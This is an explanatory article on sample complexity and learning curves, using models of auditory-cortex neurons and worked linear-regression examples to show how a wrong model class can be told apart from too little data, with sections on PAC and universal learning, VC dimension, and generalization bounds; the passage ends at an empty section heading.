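# Sample Complexity and Learning Curves: Telling a Wrong Model from Too Little Data

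## Two reasons why a model predicts badly

The sample complexity of a predictive model is the number of examples it needs to reach a stated accuracy. A learning curve plots the model's error on new examples against the number of examples used to fit it. Researchers use both when a model predicts badly, because two common causes can produce the same score. The model may rest on a wrong assumption about how the inputs relate to the outcome, or the assumption may be good enough but the researcher had too few examples to fit the model properly.

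Neurons in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound, are a long-standing example. The usual model of such a neuron is linear. It splits a sound into frequency bands and short time steps, and predicts the neuron's response at each moment as a weighted sum of the sound's power in every band over the recent past. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, a review by Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017), uses a layout with 64 bands and ten time steps, which makes 640 weights. The researcher picks the weights that bring the predicted responses closest to the recorded ones.

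According to *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses* (2016), linear models capture less than half of the reliable variance in the responses of the primary auditory cortex. Reliable variance comes from the part of the response that recurs when the same sound is repeated, so random variation in the neuron does not explain the shortfall.

One explanation is that the neuron is not linear. A linear model assumes that a tone at one frequency adds the same amount to the response whatever else is sounding, and that may be false. Harper, Schoppe and colleagues (2016), in *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity*, pursued this explanation by fitting a nonlinear network model to cortical responses to natural sounds. The other explanation is that the recording is too short to estimate 640 weights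 accurately. Thorson, Liénard and David (2015), in *The Essential Complexity of Auditory Receptive Fields*, recorded neurons in awake ferrets and compared how well more than 1,000 linear designs predicted the response to a new natural sound. Many designs with far fewer parameters predicted better than the standard one, including some that built the whole grid of weights from a few frequency filters and a few time filters. The standard model could have represented any grid built that way, so it probably predicted worse because the recording had too little data to estimate its weights accurately. At least some of the shortfall in such neurons therefore seems to come from too little data, though the neurons may also be nonlinear.

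### Model class, learner and the two kinds of curve

People use the word "model" both for a kind of function and for one particular function produced by a fit. A model class is the set of all functions that a given kind of model can represent. For the auditory neuron, the class contains one function for every possible setting of the 640 weights. A learner is a model class together with the procedure that picks one member of it from the training data. If two laboratories fit the same linear class, one by plain least squares and the other with a penalty on large weights, they have different learners, which may need quite different numbers of examples.

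Training error is the average error on the examples used to fit the model. Test error is the average error on fresh examples from the same source, so it does not measure how well the model predicts on other kinds of input. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, a 2026 study of cells in the eye, reports that models fitted only to responses to movies do not accurately predict how the same cells respond to flickering noise. A model can fail in this way even when it predicts responses to new movies well.

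A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average,

$$\bar R_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\big[R(A(S_n))\big],$$

where $S_n$ is a random training set of $n$ examples, $A$ is the learner, $A(S_n)$ is the function that the learner returns, and $R$ is that function's expected test error. The average runs over many possible training sets because a single set can be unusually lucky or unlucky.

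Many people, especially those who work with neural networks, use "learning curve" for a different plot, which shows error against training time, usually counted in passes over the same examples. Viering and Loog call that plot a training curve. They report that Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, already used "learning curve" in the training-time sense. When a training curve goes flat, more passes over the same examples have stopped helping, but new examples might still help.

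### Four parts of the test error

Four functions are enough to split the test error into its sources. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor of any kind, $f_F$ the best member of the model class $F$, $f_n$ the member of the class that fits the $n$ training examples best, and $\hat f$ the function that the fitting procedure actually returned. Then

$$R(\hat f) = \underbrace{R(f^*)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

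Everything on the right except $R(\hat f)$ cancels, so the equation holds for any model class and any measure of error. Irreducible error is the error of the best possible predictor, which remains because the outcome is noisy even when the inputs are known. Approximation error is the extra error of the best function in the class compared with that predictor. Estimation error is the further error from using finitely many examples to choose a function in the class. Optimization error is the change in error when the fitting procedure stops short of the function that fits the training data best.

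Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the split into approximation and estimation error in the 1970s. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the optimization term in 2007, and the scheme is still in use: the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) organizes its subject around the same three errors, though it measures optimization error on the training data. Bottou and Bousquet also set out how each error typically moves. With a row added for irreducible error, their scheme looks like this:

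| Part of the test error | More training examples | Larger model class | More exact fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | no change | no change | no change |
| Approximation | no change | falls | no change |
| Estimation | falls | rises | no change |
| Optimization | varies | varies | falls |

In these terms, a wrong hypothesis is a model class with a large approximation error, and too little data means a large estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but do not change the approximation error, and diagnosis from learning curves depends on this difference.

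"Wrong" has to be a matter of degree. Meyer and colleagues point out that abstract models of this type will never describe real neural data completely, so there is always some approximation error, and what matters is its size. Loog (2017) notes in *Supervised Classification* that a classifier built on a misspecified model, one that assumes the wrong shape for the data, may still perform well. A class therefore counts as a wrong hypothesis here only if its best member predicts clearly worse than the data allow.

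Whether error is irreducible or approximation error depends on which inputs the researcher measured. If an auditory neuron's response varies with the animal's alertness and nobody recorded alertness, that variation counts as irreducible error. Once the researcher records alertness and supplies it as an input, the variation becomes predictable, and a model class that cannot use alertness has a larger approximation error than before.

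Optimization error is a third possible cause of bad predictions, and how much it matters depends on the model. For a linear model with squared error, a formula gives the best weights directly, so the optimization error is zero apart from rounding. Many nonlinear models have no such formula. Their fitting procedures improve the parameters step by step and can reach different results from different starting points, and Meyer and colleagues note that in general only an exhaustive search can guarantee the best fit. Optimization error can be negative, because the function with the lowest training error need not have the lowest test error, and stopping early sometimes helps. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish small-scale problems, where the number of examples is the limit and the researcher has time to fit almost exactly, from large-scale problems, where computing time is the limit. A wrong hypothesis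 is easiest to tell from too little data on small-scale problems, which include most experiments on single neurons.

Bias is the gap between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction over many training sets, and variance is the scatter around that average. Brown and Ali (2024) show in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that bias and variance equal approximation error and estimation error, respectively, for plain least squares, but differ from them in general. The tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) treats the two pairs as the same.

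Ridge regression, the common form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, can have a large bias even when the true relationship is linear, because the penalty pulls the average prediction away from the best linear function. Bias can also be zero when the model class is too simple. In an experiment on synthetic data, Brown and Ali fitted decision trees, which predict by a series of yes-or-no splits, of increasing depth. Beyond a depth of six, the bias was zero but the approximation error was still above zero. The average of many trees can represent functions that no single tree of that depth can, so the average prediction was right although every tree was too simple.

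### What "underfitting" means

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto use the standard textbook definitions, in which a model underfits when it cannot reach a sufficiently low error on its training set and overfits when the gap between its training error and test error is too large. The course notes *Machine Learning Basics* take the same two ideas from the deep learning textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues (2016). A straight line through points that lie on a curve underfits because it misses the training points as well as the new ones.

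A flexible model with too few examples usually matches its training data closely, noise included, and then predicts new cases badly. Flexibility here is relative to the amount of data. The linear model of the auditory neuron sounds simple, but it has 640 weights. With 640 recorded time steps, it can in general reproduce every recorded value exactly and still make worthless predictions for a new sound, which is severe overfitting by the textbook definition.

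Some writers call both situations underfitting, or mix up their remedies. Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, attributes underfitting to a model that is not complex enough, but lists a larger training dataset among the ways to reduce it. More data does not help a model that is too simple for the problem, because it leaves the approximation error unchanged. Viering and Loog observe that the training error usually gets worse as the training set grows, because more points are harder to fit at once.

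The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also gives a definition that depends on the sample size. In effect, a model underfits if making it larger would lower the approximation error by more than it raised the estimation error. On this definition, the same class can overfit with 500 examples and underfit with 500,000, because more data shrinks the estimation error, so a larger class can reduce the total error.

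Training error is a useful clue, but it can mislead. If the data are very noisy, even a perfect model has a high training error, so we can't judge whether the error is low enough without an estimate of the noise. A strong penalty on large weights can also keep a model with too little data from fitting its training set closely, which makes the model look too simple when it needs more examples. It is safer to name the cause directly, as either a wrong hypothesis or too little data.

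### What depends on the answer

The two causes need different remedies. If the linear class is wrong for auditory neurons, recording for ten times as long will produce very precise weights that still predict badly, and the field needs a new theory, perhaps one in which the effect of one frequency depends on what else is sounding. If the class is adequate but the recording was too short, the remedy is a longer recording or, where the animal or the budget does not allow one, a smaller class of the kind that Thorson and colleagues tried. Giving up linearity in that case would mean discarding a good theory for lack of data. Likewise, when a nonlinear network predicts worse than a linear model on a short recording, the reason may only be that the network had too few examples.

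The test is to fit the same learner to increasing amounts of the data and plot the test error. A curve that levels off well above the irreducible error suggests a wrong hypothesis, while one that is still falling at the largest size suggests too little data. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022), a paper on models that relate stimuli and behavior to brain activity, describes the same two explanations and proposes using learning curves to estimate sample complexity and so decide between them.

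## What sample complexity measures

To decide whether a model failed for lack of data, a researcher has to know its sample complexity. In its general form this is the smallest $n$ for which

$$\Pr_{S_n}\big[\,R(A(S_n)) \le R_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

As in the definition of the learning curve, $S_n$ is a random training set of $n$ examples, $A$ is the learner and $R$ is the expected test error. The researcher chooses a reference error $R_{\text{ref}}$, the distance $\varepsilon$ above it that the model's error may reach, and the share $\delta$ of training sets that may miss this target. Some misses must be allowed because any training set may be unrepresentative by chance. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, the sample complexity is the number of examples needed for at least 95 percent of training sets of that size to give a model with error at most 0.05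 above the reference. If no $n$ is large enough, the sample complexity is infinite.

A simpler definition drops $\delta$: sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to bring the average test error within $\varepsilon$ of the reference. On a learning curve, this is the training set size at which the curve first falls to that level.

Definitions of sample complexity differ in what they take as the reference, in whether the number must hold for one source of data or for every possible source, and in whether it belongs to one learner or to the best learner for a class. These choices matter a great deal for diagnosis.

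### Two models of the same outcome

Suppose that an outcome is a weighted sum of 50 inputs plus noise. The inputs are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum (the signal) has variance 1. The noise has variance 0.25, and no predictor can have an average squared error below 0.25. For example, the inputs could be the sound power in 50 combinations of frequency band and time step, and the outcome could be a neuron's response, although in real sounds the power in neighboring bands tends to rise and fall together, so the inputs would not be independent.

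The small model, S, is linear in only five of the inputs, which carry 0.6 of the signal variance. The big model, B, is linear in all 50. S is wrong because it leaves out 45 inputs that carry the other 0.4, so even its best member has an error of 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65. B contains the true function, and its best member has an error of 0.25. The 0.40 counts as approximation error because the researcher recorded all 50 inputs.

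She fits both models by least squares without a constant term. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove an exact formula for the expected test error in this setting, which Breiman and Freedman had already worked out in 1983 for models with no more inputs than examples. With $d$ inputs and at least $d+2$ examples,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}] = s\Big(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\Big),$$

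where $s$ is the error of the best member of the class, 0.65 for S and 0.25 for B. Because the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the test error of any fitted model equals $s$ plus the squared distance between its weights and the best weights. For Gaussian inputs the expected squared distance is $s/(n-d-1)$ per weight, and there are $d$ weights. In the fit of S, the omitted inputs act like extra noise, which is why the formula uses 0.65 and not 0.25.

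The expected training error is $s(1-d/n)$, because a fit with $d$ free weights absorbs a share $d/n$ of the noise in its own training set. The two formulas give these values:

| Training examples | S, training error | S, test error | B, training error | B, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.596 | 0.710 | 0.042 | 1.639 |
| 100 | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.125 | 0.505 |
| 500 | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.225 | 0.278 |
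| no limit | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With 60 examples, B predicts worse than a rule that always answers zero, which has an error of 1.25. A researcher who stopped there would prefer S and might conclude that the other 45 inputs don't affect the outcome. B overtakes S at 80 examples.

With 100 examples, both models still predict badly, but for different reasons. The error of S consists of 0.25 irreducible error, 0.40 approximation error and about 0.035 estimation error. B has the same irreducible error, no approximation error and about 0.255 estimation error.

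### An absolute target or the best member of the class

Suppose the researcher wants a test error of at most 0.30. For B, the estimation error $12.5/(n-51)$ must fall to 0.05, which takes 301 examples. Every member of S's class has an error of at least 0.65, so S never reaches the target, and its sample complexity for that target is infinite.

Learning theorists often use the error of the best member of the class as the reference instead, since a learner that must return a member of the class cannot do better. Sample complexity is then the number of examples the learner needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of that error. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, S needs only 71 examples and B again needs 301. By this number alone, S looks like the better model because it needs less than a quarter as much data.

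Relative sample complexity cannot reveal a wrong hypothesis, because it subtracts the error of the best member of the class from the test error. This removes both the irreducible error and the approximation error, leaving only estimation and optimization error. In the extreme case, a class whose only member always predicts zero has a relative sample complexity of zero, since there is nothing to learn, but its error stays at 1.25 however much data is added.

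Results on least squares in general support the same conclusion. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) studies the worst-case gap between the fitted model and the best linear one. Under mild conditions on the inputs, when $n$ is much larger than $d$, this gap is close to $\sigma^2 d/n$ whether or not the true relationship is linear. Here $\sigma^2$ is a cap on the average squared error of the best linear model at any given input. The amount of data needed to find the best linear model is therefore almost no guide to whether a linear model is a good choice.

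An absolute target keeps the approximation error in the comparison, so if the best member of the class misses the target, no number of examples will help. Conversely, if no number of examples is enough, the model is wrong, provided two conditions hold. First, some predictor must be able to reach the target. If the researcher had set the target at 0.20, both models would have had infinite sample complexity, even though B is exactly right, so she needs to estimate the irreducible error before setting the target. Second, the learner must approach the best member of its class as the data grow. A learner with a heavy fixed penalty on large weights may not, and then the penalty may be at fault.

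The two versions agree whenever the class contains the best possible predictor, as they do for B. Much of the classical theory assumes something like this. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, defines sample complexity by an absolute error rate $\varepsilon$, but assumes that the true function belongs to the class and the labels contain no noise, so the best member has zero error. A bound proved in this setting gives a number of examples that is enough if the hypothesis is right, but it cannot be used to check whether the hypothesis is right.

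The counts so far are based on the excess over the best member, averaged over training sets. In this example the excess is distributed as $s$ times the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables with $d$ and $n-d+1$ degrees of freedom, so we can also calculate the version of sample complexity with $\delta$. Only a little over half of the training sets with 301 examples bring B within 0.05 of its best. For 95 percent of training sets to do so, B needs about 400 examples, and S needs about 150, compared with 71 on average. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more examples. To come within 0.01 of its best on average, S needs 331 examples and B needs 1,301.

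### One source or every source

The figure of 301 holds for one source of data. If the noise had variance 1 instead of 0.25, the same learner would need 1,051 examples to come within 0.05 of its best. Sample complexity therefore depends on the data source as well as the model, unless the definition covers all sources at once.

Hanneke defines sample complexity as the smallest number of examples some learner needs to reach error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, for every distribution of the inputs and every true function in the class. This definition belongs to the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

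Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that the PAC framework bounds only the upper envelope of learning curves, which is the highest point any source's curve reaches at each sample size. The source that reaches that point can change as the sample grows, but in practice the source stays fixed while the researcher collects more data.

The envelope can fall much more slowly than any of the curves under it. Suppose that the right answer is "no" for most cases and "yes" for a rare kind that has probability $p$. A learner answers "no" to everything until its training set contains one of the rare cases, after which it gets both kinds right. Its expected error is $p(1-p)^n$, the probability that a new case is rare and that none of the $n$ examples was. For any fixed $p$ this falls exponentially. With $p = 0.1$ and 100 examples it is about three in a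 million. But the worst source for 100 examples has $p = 1/101$, which gives an error of 0.0037, and the worst source for 1,000 examples has $p = 1/1001$, which gives 0.00037. Ten times the data therefore cuts the envelope only tenfold.

*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) applies the same distinction to learning from buyers' valuations and explains how it affects proofs that a task is hard. A PAC proof may pick a new worst source at each sample size, as the example above did with $p$. A proof about single sources must meet the much stronger requirement of finding one source that stays hard at infinitely many sample sizes.

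To diagnose one neuron, a researcher needs the version for one source, which is also the version she can measure. Bousquet and colleagues point out that an ordinary learning curve comes from training sets of increasing size drawn from the same source. To observe the PAC rate, she would have to repeat the measurement on many sources and keep only the worst error.

An infinite worst-case sample complexity also does not show that the hypothesis is wrong. Bousquet and colleagues show that a class can have learning curves that fall exponentially for every source and still not be PAC learnable, even though the true function belongs to the class. Mourtada describes a similar case for linear models. If an input variable is zero with positive probability, a training set may contain no example that shows its effect, and its weight could be arbitrarily large. The worst-case expected error is then infinite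 at every sample size, even when the relationship is linear.

### The best learner or a given learner

Hanneke's definition gives the sample complexity of a class, because it requires only that some suitable learner exists. That learner need not return a member of the class. Each learner also has its own sample complexity, which may be larger than the class's.

In classification without noise, a simple learner returns any classifier in the class that labels every training example correctly. The classical upper bound on the number of examples such a learner needs exceeds the known lower bound for the class by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Hanneke closed this gap in 2015 with a majority vote over classifiers, each trained on a carefully chosen part of the data.

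A much simpler vote, among three classifiers each fitted to a separate third of the data, turned out to be enough. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, and their mistakes overlap little because the thirds are independent. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that this rule achieves the best possible bound on average error, and that a single classifier fitted to all the data cannot. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, then proved the matching result for the version with $\delta$. The improvement comes from the procedure alone, since the class and the data stay the same. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound is ten million, so the theorem shows how the number of examples grows but not how many a researcher should collect.

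For linear models with squared error, the two numbers can coincide. Mourtada proves that when the true relationship is linear, no learner has a smaller worst-case expected error over all possible weights than plain least squares, whatever the input distribution. So for Gaussian inputs and this noise level, 301 is the sample complexity of both least squares and the 50-input linear class. Gaussian inputs are nearly the easiest case, since Mourtada's general lower bound implies that no input distribution could bring the figure below 299.

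That guarantee covers all possible weights, but some learners do better on particular weights. Always predicting zero beats B at 60 examples because the true weights are small, and would fail badly if they were large. Adding a well-chosen penalty on large weights would also lower B's error at 60 examples. Researchers who report that a model class needs more data should therefore say which learner they used.

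### A measure of how complex a model is

Ivanova and colleagues propose sample complexity not only for diagnosis but also as a measure of how complex a model is. They write about mapping models, which link a set of features, such as properties of a picture or the activity inside an artificial neural network, to recorded brain activity. Neuroscientists usually sort these into linear ones, which they treat as simple, and nonlinear ones, which they treat as complex. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the division is too coarse. A linear model that uses three features is easier to interpret than one that uses 500, for example, and a nonlinear model with a well-defined form may be fairly simple. They suggest measuring complexity on a graded scale and compare three ways to do it:

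| Measure | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of free parameters | Easy to obtain | Can miss differences that matter, such as sparsity or architecture |
| Minimum description length | Captures more of those differences, by taking account of correlations between parameters | Needs a prior distribution over the models, which can be hard to specify |
| Sample complexity | Comparable across architectures, and of immediate practical use | Does not necessarily reflect how wide a range of functions the class can express |

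Parameter counts are usually used in criteria such as Akaike's, which balance how well a model fits against a penalty for each parameter. By this count, a linear and a nonlinear model with the same number of parameters are equally complex, although the nonlinear one can often express far more. A model that ends up with nonzero weights on only a few of its features is also counted as just as complex as one that spreads its weight over all of them.

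Minimum description length is the length of the shortest encoding of a model in some agreed code. A model with few nonzero weights has a short encoding, so this measure reflects sparsity. But the length depends on the code, and choosing a code amounts to deciding in advance which models are more probable. Ivanova and colleagues suggest using it to compare feature sets. If two sets predict brain activity equally well, the one whose mapping has the shorter description may be the better account of the neural data.

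Sample complexity needs no such code, and it applies in the same way to a linear regression and a deep network. However, models S and B suggest that measuring complexity and diagnosing a failed model need different versions of the definition. For an absolute target of 0.30, S has infinite sample complexity and B needs 301 examples, so the five-parameter model would count as more complex. For a target relative to the best member, S needs 71 examples and B needs 301, which is a sensible ranking but cannot show that S is wrong. The relative version is also an imperfect measure of complexity because it depends on the noise. B has ten times as many parameters as S but needs only about four times as many examples, because the signal that S leaves out acts as noise and makes S's five weights harder to estimate.

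Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that sample complexity is not always easy to compute in advance. They also note that few studies in their field report learning curves, in some cases perhaps because no large enough dataset exists. The exception they name is a group of brain-imaging studies that predict people's behavior or demographic traits from correlations between the activity of brain regions. Some of these studies found a marked advantage for nonlinear models, while others found that linear models did just as well even when trained on several thousand brain images.

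## Why sample complexity is hard to calculate in advance

Model B needed 301 examples, a figure calculated from a formula without any data. This was possible because the outcome was known to be a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs plus noise with variance 0.25. A researcher who records from a real neuron knows none of this. Learning theory has methods that need less information, but each still requires some fact about the data that she doesn't have.

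### Without an assumption, no number is enough

Suppose she assumes nothing about how the inputs determine the response. For simplicity, let each of the 50 inputs be either high or low, with all $2^{50}$ combinations equally likely, and let the response follow any yes-or-no rule based on the combination. An example of one combination then gives no information about the others. Averaged over all possible rules, any learner is wrong on half of the combinations missing from its training set. To reduce the error to 0.05, the training set must cover 90 percent of the combinations, which takes about 2.6 quadrillion random examples.

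If the inputs vary continuously, no finite number of examples is enough for every source. For any number of examples $n$, some source has $1{,}000n$ equally likely inputs. The training set covers at most a thousandth of them, so any learner's error, averaged over all rules, is at least 0.4995, and its error on at least one rule must be that high. This is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem.

Bousquet and colleagues describe learners whose error, under mild conditions, approaches zero on every source without noise as the sample grows, but nobody can guarantee how fast. For any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a source that keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. One such rate, $1/\ln(\ln n)$, is still 0.25 when the sample size $n$ is $5 \times 10^{23}$.

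Every finite sample complexity therefore depends on some assumption about the data, usually that the true function belongs to the model class.

### What the VC dimension gives

For yes-or-no predictions, the standard measure of how much a model class can express is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs yes or no, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

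For example, rules that answer yes when a sound is at least as loud as some threshold can shatter any single loudness, because the threshold can lie below it or above it. They can't shatter two different loudnesses, because no threshold gives a yes to the quieter sound and a no to the louder one, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines that split a plane into a yes side and a no side can shatter three points that don't all lie on one line. They can't shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of these lines is therefore 3. For linear rules without a constant term, the VC dimension equals the number of inputs. If the researcher only wants to predict whether a response is above average, S has a VC dimension of 5 and B has one of 50.

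If the class contains the true rule and the labels have no noise, the best learner's expected error on the worst source is about $d/n$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. If the class may not contain the true rule, or the labels are noisy, the learner's excess error over the best rule in the class falls only as $\sqrt{d/n}$, and reducing that excess to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For B and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, these formulas give 1,000 and 20,000 examples, respectively. To choose between them, the researcher has to know whether B contains the true rule, which is what she wanted to find out. Even then the figure is rough, because the VC dimension determines the sample complexity only up to a large constant factor, as *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's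 Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) notes.

Both bounds also have to hold for the worst possible data source. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that bounds of this kind can't be much tighter, because for every class some input distribution gives an error about as large as the bound allows. But they also cite experiments on handwritten digits and characters in which networks sometimes predicted well after training on considerably fewer examples than they had weights. Those networks presumably had a VC dimension $d$ close to their number of weights, and with fewer than $d$ examples the bound gives no guarantee.

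### Computing the VC dimension

We can work out the VC dimension of linear rules by hand, but for an arbitrary class, even a computer with complete information may fail to find it. Suppose a table lists the output of each of 1,000 functions on each of 1,000 inputs. The VC dimension is at most nine, because shattering ten inputs takes 1,024 functions. The direct method is to check every set of nine inputs, and there are more than $10^{21}$ of them.

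Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, proved that no method is much faster than this, even if an estimate within a factor of about two is good enough. Their proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that every algorithm for certain logic puzzles takes exponentially long. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, Manurangsi showed that no fast algorithm can do substantially better than always answering 1. Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues (2025), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension*, found little special structure that makes the problem easy. For example, an exact answer is feasible when every function outputs yes for only a few inputs, and an answer that is off by at most one is feasible when only a few functions output yes for each input.

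The table for a neural network would be too large to write down. With a million 32-bit weights, it would have $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ columns, a number with 9.6 million digits. When a class is given as a formula or circuit instead of a table, even deciding whether its VC dimension is zero is NP-hard, according to Manurangsi and Rubinstein.

In practice, the main obstacle is probably that the sample sizes calculated from the VC dimension are far too high. Computing the VC dimension itself is probably a smaller problem, since the hardness results concern arbitrary classes, and for neural networks mathematicians have derived bounds on it from the number of weights.

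### How far off the bounds are

A simpler bound, for classes with finitely many functions, shows the size of the gap. Take a function whose true error is above $\varepsilon$. The probability that it gets all $n$ training examples right is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If the class $H$ has $|H|$ functions, the probability that at least one such function fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

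$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With that many examples, any function in the class that fits them all has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Computers store weights with finite precision, so the functions a neural network can represent form a finite class. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2.2 billion examples, and the confidence term adds only 300 of them. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, reach 99 percent accuracy on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, about 37,000 times fewer. With 60,000 examples, the bound on the error is 370, or 37,000 percent. Researchers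 call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

This calculation assumes that the network fits every training example. Without that assumption, the corresponding bound for keeping training and test error within 0.01 of each other is about 110 billion examples.

The bound is loose partly because it treats every function with an error above 1 percent as if its error were exactly 1 percent. Haussler and colleagues instead group the functions by their true error. Suppose a class has a million functions, of which one is correct, 1,000 have an error of 5 percent and the rest are wrong half the time. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the simple bound gives about 1,680 examples. Adding up the groups separately gives 194, because a few dozen examples rule out nearly all the functions that are wrong half the time. But the researcher can only do this calculation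 by knowing how many functions have each level of error, which depends on the input distribution and the true function.

The other reason is that training doesn't pick freely among all the functions in the class. Haussler and colleagues cite a conjecture by Vapnik that the usual training procedure for neural networks can reach only a limited subset of them. For the simple bound to give 60,000 examples, the class would need to have about $2^{861}$ functions, as if the network were described by 861 bits instead of 32 million bits.

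### Bounds for large trained networks

Newer bounds make use of this. Some depend on how much one can compress a trained network. Others, called PAC-Bayes bounds, depend on how far training has moved the network from a prior, a probability distribution over networks that the researcher fixes in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces their history to 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network trained on MNIST. Their bound holds for a stochastic network, one whose weights vary at random. The later bounds for large language models hold for compressed versions, such as LLaMA 2 with its weights rounded to two bits, and not necessarily for the originals.

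*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives bounds on the loss of two small language models. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples, compared with 15.62 bits for random guessing. With 32,000 samples, the bound is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound with 200,000 samples is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. With 200,000 samples, both bounds are about twice the losses measured on the samples, which are 7.37 bits for GPT-2 Small and 6.43 for Gemma-2B.

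These bounds depend heavily on the choice of prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that when researchers optimize only the text of a prompt, an uninformative prior can still make the bound vacuous, especially with few examples, and that a prior can tighten the bound if it captures structure specific to the data. A researcher who had such a prior would already know something about the answer. Most of these bounds also apply to an already trained model. A held-out test set measures that model's error more directly, and the researcher can't use the bound to work out how many examples she should have collected.

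### The possible shapes of the curve

Bousquet and colleagues studied the learning curves of single sources. They proved that if the class contains the truth and has at least three functions, the best curve falls exponentially, falls as $1/n$, or can be arbitrarily slow.

The shape of the best learning curve depends on whether a player can keep a game of questions going forever. At each step, the player picks an input and hears yes or no, and some function in the class must fit all the answers so far. If no strategy lets the player continue forever whatever the answers are, the best curve is exponential. If thresholds can lie anywhere on a line, the player can continue forever by halving the remaining interval, and the best curve falls as $1/n$. If thresholds must be whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, a single yes leaves only finitely many candidates, so the game ends and the curve is exponential.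 The best curve is arbitrarily slow if the player can continue forever even when asking about $k$ inputs at step $k$, with any combination of answers possible.

These results leave out the constants, which depend on the source. Bousquet and colleagues describe a class of rules for inputs divided into groups of one, two, three and so on. Each rule labels some members of a single group positive and everything else negative. Every source gives an exponential learning curve, but a learner needs 22 examples to bring its average error down to 0.05 if the inputs are drawn evenly from a group of ten, and 23 million if they are drawn evenly from a group of ten million.

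Later work covers classes that may not contain the truth. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, settled that case for the best learner. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, and Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, studied the plain procedure of picking the function with the lowest training error. The possible rates are:

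| | Best learner | Lowest training error |
|---|---|---|
| Class contains the truth | $e^{-n}$, $1/n$, or arbitrarily slow | $e^{-n}$, $1/n$, $(\log n)/n$, or arbitrarily slow |
| Class may not contain the truth | $e^{-n}$, nearly $e^{-n}$, somewhat faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, or arbitrarily slow | $e^{-n}$, somewhat faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, or arbitrarily slow |

The bottom row describes the excess error over the best member of the class, so it leaves out the approximation error. A class with finitely many functions has an exponential rate in both rows, so a fast-falling curve is no evidence that the class is right.

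### Predicting the curve itself

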